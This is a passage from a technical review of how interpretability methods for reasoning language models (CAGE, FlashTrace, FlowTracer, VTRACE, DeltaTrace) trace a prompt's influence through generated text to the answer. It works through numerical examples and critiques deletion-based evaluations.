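The first sum is the direct influence, and the second is the influence that returns through the generated text. A backward pass over one finished text gives the slope for a single r in the first sum. The second sum also depends on the answers that would have followed texts the model didn't write. Reinforcement learning estimates this kind of sum by sampling many texts.

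With the text fixed, the clue can still change the hidden states at the generated positions, and the answer depends on those states. The "direct" effect here includes this influence and excludes only the clue's effect on which tokens the model chose.

### Passing credit back through the written tokens

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to trace credit through generated text. It applies any ordinary attribution method to each generated token in turn, scoring all the tokens before it, whether they come from the prompt or from the model. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales each row of scores to add up to 1. The result is a matrix A of shares, from which it computes

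Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

As in attribution graphs, this is a finite sum over routes.

Suppose a prompt has two parts, p₁ and p₂, and the model generates two sentences, g₁ and then g₂. The attribution for g₁ assigns 0.8 to p₁ and 0.2 to p₂. The attribution for g₂ assigns 0.1 to p₁, 0.3 to p₂ and 0.6 to g₁, so p₂ has a higher direct score than p₁. When g₁'s 0.6 is divided between p₁ and p₂ according to their shares of g₁, the total for p₁ is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the total for p₂ is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so p₁ now has the higher score.

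Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of keeping only the direct prompt scores. They used two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B), two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B) and five base methods, and scored whole sentences. There were three tasks:

- Facts: the model repeats three of nine claims from its prompt, and the method explains two of them.
- Math: the model solves school arithmetic problems, to which the researchers added irrelevant sentences.
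- MorehopQA: the model answers questions that require several facts and some reasoning.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40 per cent, comes from a coverage measure on the Math task. Coverage is the fraction of the original problem's sentences whose share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, but most of the gain came from two base methods that remove or replace sentences, where the gain averaged 87 per cent. With IG, and with IG multiplied by attention, coverage rose by only about 6 per cent on average and fell in three of eight comparisons.

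The deletion tests are more consistent. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001. The average improvement was 16 per cent on Math and 11 per cent on the other two tasks.

### Reasoning that absorbs the credit

The share of credit that stops at the generated text depends on the text's length. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to the final answers of Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long document. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the share of relevance assigned to that reasoning rose from about 80 per cent to over 90. The share of key tokens found in the tenth of input tokens ranked highest by relevance fell from 26 per cent to below 10. The ranking left out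 generated tokens, so a uniform drop in the prompt tokens' scores can't explain this fall, and their order must have become less accurate too.

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients to score each reasoning token's influence on the answer, and reports that only a small fraction of a typical trace contributes meaningfully. By design, the attribution stops at the reasoning tokens, so the scores can help choose text for training but don't show which parts of the prompt led to the useful steps.

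Tracing every step back is expensive, since an ordinary method has to run once for each generated token. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of tokens as one target. At each layer, it adds up the vectors of the tokens in the span to get Y, and adds up what one source contributed to them to get Z. The source's score is

max(0, ‖Y‖₁ − ‖Y − Z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If Y = (3, 1), a contribution of (2, 0) scores 2, because removing it would shrink Y by that much. A contribution of (−1, 0) scores 0, because removing it would make Y larger.

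The first pass, or hop, scores earlier tokens by their contribution to the answer. The reasoning tokens' scores then become their weights in the target for the next hop, and the process repeats back towards the prompt. Each hop takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. They also found that even one recursive hop improved the results.

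Adding the vectors first can hide an influence. If two tokens in the span have values of 3 and −3 along the only relevant direction, Y is zero and every source scores zero. Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much of a source's information reaches the span, not direct causal effects. They rely on deletion tests to connect the scores to causal effects.

FlowTracer answers a slightly different question. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, wanted to find which generated tokens deserve most credit for a right or wrong answer, so that reinforcement learning could concentrate on them. They average the model's attention weights over heads and the middle third of its layers, and use the average attention from token k to an earlier token i as the link Wᵢₖ. For each token they then compute how much influence can reach the answer:

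h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ · h(k), with h = 1 at the answer

Rescaling each link Wᵢₖ to Wᵢₖ · h(k)/h(i) makes the links out of every token sum to 1 and removes routes that never reach the answer.

For example, suppose two reasoning tokens each give half their attention to a question token, and the answer gives 0.4 of its attention to the first reasoning token and 0.1 to the second. Their h values are 0.4 and 0.1, and the question token's is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The rescaled links from the question token are 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.2, so four fifths of its flow passes through the first reasoning token. Every question token starts with the same amount of flow, so the method is better suited to finding important steps than to ranking the words of the question.

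The tokens with the highest flow tended to be punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators. Since FlowTracer uses only attention weights, it ignores what the model copies from a token. A heavily attended comma with a value vector near zero would score the same as one that carries a summary of the sentence.

### Adding up every route

An input may also influence the answer through many weak routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe such a case in a model that reasons about images. The relevant evidence was a patch showing an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest route, and 2nd by the sum of all routes.

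Their method, VTRACE, first measures how closely the vector that attention copies from one token matches the total update at a later token. It keeps only positive matches and averages them over the layers. For image and prompt tokens, it first subtracts the average vector for tokens of the same kind. It then divides all the links by the largest one, which gives a matrix Ŵ, and computes

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

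A γ below 1 would discount longer routes, but the default is 1, so the only discount comes from the links themselves, which are at most 1 after the division. Finally, VTRACE rescales the image scores so that the balance between image and text matches the effects of masking each.

In one analysis, counting only direct links gave the image 0.7 per cent of the credit for the answer. Including routes of up to two links raised this to 1.6 per cent, routes of up to eight to 6.2 per cent, and all routes to 8.5 per cent. The deletion tests are better evidence of whether the image's share is correct, since a larger share doesn't show that. When Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, the deletion score for images and text together (lower is better) was 0.187 with all routes and 0.273 with direct links only.

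### Shares, signs and discounts

CAGE, FlashTrace, FlowTracer and VTRACE all multiply the links along a route. This assumes that g₂ uses p₁'s contribution to g₁ in the same proportion as everything else in g₁. Suppose g₁ is the sentence "Tom has 12 apples left". The story in p₁ accounts for most of its wording and gets 0.8, while p₂ supplies the number and gets 0.2. If g₂ uses only the number, all of g₁'s share should go to p₂, making the totals 0.1 for p₁ and 0.9 for p₂ instead of 0.58 and 0.42.

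Scoring tokens separately reduces this problem because "12" then has its own row, but even one token can carry several kinds of information. Feature-level graphs could in principle separate those kinds, although each graph covers only one forward pass.

Making each row add up to 1 also discards the strength of the evidence. Raw scores of 8 and 2 produce the same shares as 0.08 and 0.02, so CAGE divides a full unit of credit even for a sentence that the prompt hardly influenced. FlowTracer's rescaling has the same effect on links out of a token.

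Without normalisation, scores could grow without limit or flip signs along a route. Walker and Ewetz tested their normalisation, which clips scores and rescales rows, on 100 MorehopQA inputs. With perturbation as the base method on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without rescaling, and 0.214 without rescaling or clipping. With IG multiplied by attention, however, clipping without rescaling scored 0.346, slightly better than the full method's 0.351, so the claim that dropping either step consistently worsens the results is too strong.

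Clipping negative contributions to zero discards some support for the answer as well as opposition to it. Suppose a prompt word makes a misleading sentence less likely, but the model writes the sentence anyway, and it lowers the probability of the right answer. Both links are negative, so the word's influence on the answer through that sentence is positive, but CAGE sets both links to zero. FlashTrace and VTRACE also discard negative contributions, and attention weights have no sign.

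*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that signed scores are practical if the target is a measured change. The method replaces chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text marker, keeps the response fixed, and records the change in the response's log-probability. Its backward pass replaces each local slope with the actual change in output divided by the actual change in input between the two runs. At products, it splits the interaction equally between the factors, as MambaLIFT does. The positive and negative token scores add up exactly to the measured change.

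DeltaTrace had a lower (better) deletion score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. On mathematics problems, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. This doesn't show that the signs caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in most other ways. For a second deletion measure, Liang and colleagues set DeltaTrace's negative scores to zero, and it still did better on 11 of the 13 tasks.

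Methods must also choose how to discount or cut off long routes. In VTRACE, the largest link anywhere in the text affects how much long routes count. Suppose one patch has a direct link of 0.2 to the answer, and another reaches it through two links of 0.4. If 0.4 is the largest link, the first patch scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. If an unrelated pair of tokens has a link of 1, the scores become 0.2 and 0.16, and the first patch ranks higher.

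The best value of γ also depends on the links. Yuan and colleagues found that 1 worked best for VTRACE, but about 0.5 was best when they applied the same sum to an older method. FlashTrace users have to choose the number of hops. Liang and colleagues used three to test whether it found the relevant evidence, but one in deletion tests. Because the totals depend on such settings, they can't be read as the size of an effect, though they can still rank tokens usefully.

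### What a fixed response can test

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from masking parts of the prompt and rescoring a response that the model has already written. Yuan and colleagues, for example, generate one response per question and freeze it for every method and every deletion. This makes the comparison fair, and it avoids the noise of sampling. But the score for a response with reasoning r and answer a has two parts:

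log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

The first part measures how likely the prompt made this particular reasoning, and the second measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer. In the opening example, removing the clue lowers the log-probability of "A, then 7" by 1.56. Of this, 1.50 comes from line A and 0.05 from the answer (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). In a response with hundreds of reasoning tokens and a short answer, the score may depend mostly on the wording of the reasoning.

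If line B led to 7 just as often as line A does, the clue's total effect on the answer would fall from 0.645 to 0.05, because the model would usually reach 7 either way. The probabilities of the finished response would not change, so removing the clue would still lower its score by 1.56. A test that rescores only this response therefore gives the same result for the original model and the changed one. CAGE has the same limitation, since it attributes only the tokens the model wrote.

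Some tests avoid the fixed response by checking whether a method finds the sentences known to contain the answer. Their results can disagree with those of deletion tests. When the model had to retrieve eight values for eight different keys, DeltaTrace found 13.6 per cent of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 7.7 per cent, but FlashTrace had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.352 against 0.429. Finding the right sentences also doesn't prove that the model relied on them, particularly if it could have answered from other information.

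### Letting the model write again

Measuring the missing influence requires the model to generate new text. Dong and colleagues did this for FlowTracer, using Qwen3-4B-Base on school arithmetic problems. They blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens, let the model generate again, and compared the answers.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
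| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The order supports FlowTracer's ranking. However, the method chooses tokens partly because they receive a lot of attention, so blocking them also removes more of what the model normally attends to. A stricter control would block random tokens that receive the same total attention. The paper describes the effect of blocking random or low-flow tokens as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that blocking random tokens changed 29.5 per cent of answers.

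This experiment measures the effect of preventing later text from drawing on certain tokens, including any changes in what the model goes on to write. It doesn't separate the prompt's direct influence from its influence through the intermediate text, which requires varying the prompt and that text separately. The table applies several possible designs to the opening example.

| Experiment | Change in the chance of 7 | Effect measured |
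|---|---|---|
| Remove the clue, keep line A | 0.05 | Direct effect of the clue |
| Keep the clue, use lines sampled without it | 0.595 | Feedback-mediated effect of the clue |
| Remove the clue, sample a new line | 0.645 | Total effect of the clue |
| Keep the clue, replace A with B | 0.85 | Effect of A compared with B |
| Keep the clue, resample the line | 0.085 | Effect of A compared with the model's usual text |

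The last two rows both test line A, but their results differ by a factor of ten. Resampling usually produces A again, so the average answer hardly changes even though the answer depends heavily on A. Counting only the samples that differ from A would give a score of 0.85. A low score from plain resampling can therefore mean either that a step is unimportant or that the model nearly always produces it.

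Resampling has the advantage of producing text the model could have written, whereas editing a line or blocking attention may create a situation that never arises in normal use. Its main drawback is noise. With 100 runs with the clue and 100 without, the standard error of the total effect is about 0.05, as large as the direct effect itself. Measuring the direct effect for one finished text takes only two forward passes, because each gives the probability of the answer without sampling.
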